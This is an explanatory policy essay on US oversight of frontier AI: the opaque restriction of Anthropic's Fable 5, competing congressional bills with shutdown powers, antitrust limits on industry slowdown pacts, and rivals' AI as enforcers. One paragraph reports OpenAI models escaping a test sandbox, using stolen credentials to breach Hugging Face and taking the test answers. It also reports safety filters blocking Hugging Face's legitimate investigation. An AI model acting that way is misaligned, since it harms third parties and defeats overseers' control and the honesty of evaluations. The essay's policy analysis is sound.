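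OpenAI got milder treatment than Anthropic, but it had not yet released its model and had been showing it to officials for some time, while Fable 5 was already in public use. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell whether the government was responding to these differences or preferred one company to the other. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the opaque standards in a letter, which Senator Gillibrand's office described in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

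The department can work more openly. In November, it restricted remote access to advanced chips by publishing a rule that every company could read (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several replacements for this improvised system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to MINT Research.

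| Bill | Who would check the models | Power to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
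| AI Kill Switch Act | Auditors or forensic reviewers | Homeland Security could restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident |

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be the nearest equivalent to IAEA inspectors. They would work continuously, as inspectors do at some large reprocessing plants, and would test models before a company used them, even internally. This would expose more trade secrets than nuclear accounting does. The amount of plutonium at a plant is of little value to a competitor, but an evaluator might see an unreleased model and how the company made it. Developers could fairly ask for limits on where evaluators work afterwards.

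The same draft would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Companies could therefore face shutdowns before the standards meant to govern them took effect, as Anthropic complained in June.

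Hashim and colleagues point out that requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Although this sounds like the harshest of these rules, a developer might prefer a written approval process to OpenAI's experience, provided that officials had to decide by a deadline.

The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific about when the government could act. Its triggers include a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably not have met any of them. A company could petition against an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

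The bill's fine for disobeying an emergency order, which could be $20 million a day, would deter the largest developers least. The smallest companies the bill covers have $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, and could not ignore such a fine for long. A company with $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to keep disobeying, at least for a while.

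None of these bills is law, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

### Agreements among firms

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down or to meet a common safety standard. Each would then have consented to its own limits, which a treaty or statute would not require. But such an agreement would not bind a developer that stayed out, and it might be illegal.

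American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and good intentions are not a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Coe and Vaynman compared the NPT to a cartel. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models might legally be one, and a court could reject a safety defence for the same reason it did in 1978.

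In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. This looks like a weak case if public statements are the main evidence, because competitors can want the same thing without agreeing to act together. Companies are also allowed to jointly ask the government for laws that would restrict them. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, made a similar request in July, asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, according to Representative Whitesides's office.

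Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from talking to one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are already drafting a common scale for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. A bill described in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, would let companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses.

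A waiver for an actual slowdown would be riskier for everyone else, because the largest developers could use it to protect their lead or keep prices up. Smaller companies and customers would therefore want a regulator to supervise it.

### A rival's AI as the enforcer

Developers would have most to fear from an enforcer that also competed with them. Critch predicted that a laboratory planning a pivotal act would frighten other laboratories into racing, and thought they would learn of the plan from staff who changed jobs. No leading laboratory has announced such a plan, so the evidence for his prediction is indirect.

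Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that fear of a rival helped to create the company. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two other founders told Musk in 2017 that they shared his concern about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The founders feared a rival's dominance more than sabotage, and they had other reasons for starting a laboratory, but their reaction is the kind Critch described.

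In July 2026 one company's AI broke into another's computers without anyone planning it. MINT Research reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 and an unreleased model when the models escaped the test environment. They reached the internet, used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test. Safety filters on leading commercial models then blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so it used a Chinese model that it could run itself. A laboratory that expected an attack by a rival's AI would have a similar reason to build its own defences, which might mean building a more powerful AI.

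Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, members of the House responded by proposing regulation in the FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch bills. This fits another of Critch's arguments, that a developer can show outsiders what AI can do and leave the enforcement to them. But the break-in was an accident that the company disclosed, so it is a poor test of how rivals would react to a deliberate attack.

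A government could instead authorize one company's formally verified AI to inspect the other companies. Even if the AI provably reported only violations, those companies could still ask whether it would inspect its owner as strictly. The IAEA has less of this problem because it does not compete with the companies it inspects.

The Fable 5 case raised a milder form of the same concern. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models but also makes its own. There is no sign that Amazon's researchers acted for commercial reasons, and the two companies later worked together on the problem. But if a single report can lead to a product being taken off the market, competitors have a reason to look for problems to report.

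### Principle and commercial interest

Anthropic and OpenAI both had money at stake when they objected to the restrictions, so their objections need independent support. Their complaint about procedure has support from legal writers at Just Security and the *Harvard Law Review*, who don't sell AI models, and from R Street, a free-market think tank that criticized the lack of published criteria. R Street would probably dislike most regulation of AI, but the Democratic senators who made a similar complaint want more of it.

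Anthropic's other main argument was that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing a model for one of them would halt nearly all new releases. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but outsiders can check it by trying similar techniques on other companies' models. If the techniques work there too, the government needs either a higher threshold for withdrawing models or a reason why Fable 5 was different.

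A company's motives matter more when it offers to help write the rules. In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had circulated. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Anthropic may have proposed what it thought Congress would pass, but the draft is still a reason to question how strict a process it wanted.

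If Congress did pass a law with published standards for all large developers and quick appeals, a company that still objected would be objecting to the limits themselves. It might have evidence that its model was safe, or complain that Chinese competitors faced no such limits. That complaint is commercial, but it also concerns safety if customers would move to a less careful developer. American law alone can't solve that problem, so a developer could consistently oppose a national limit and support the same limit in a treaty that China had joined.
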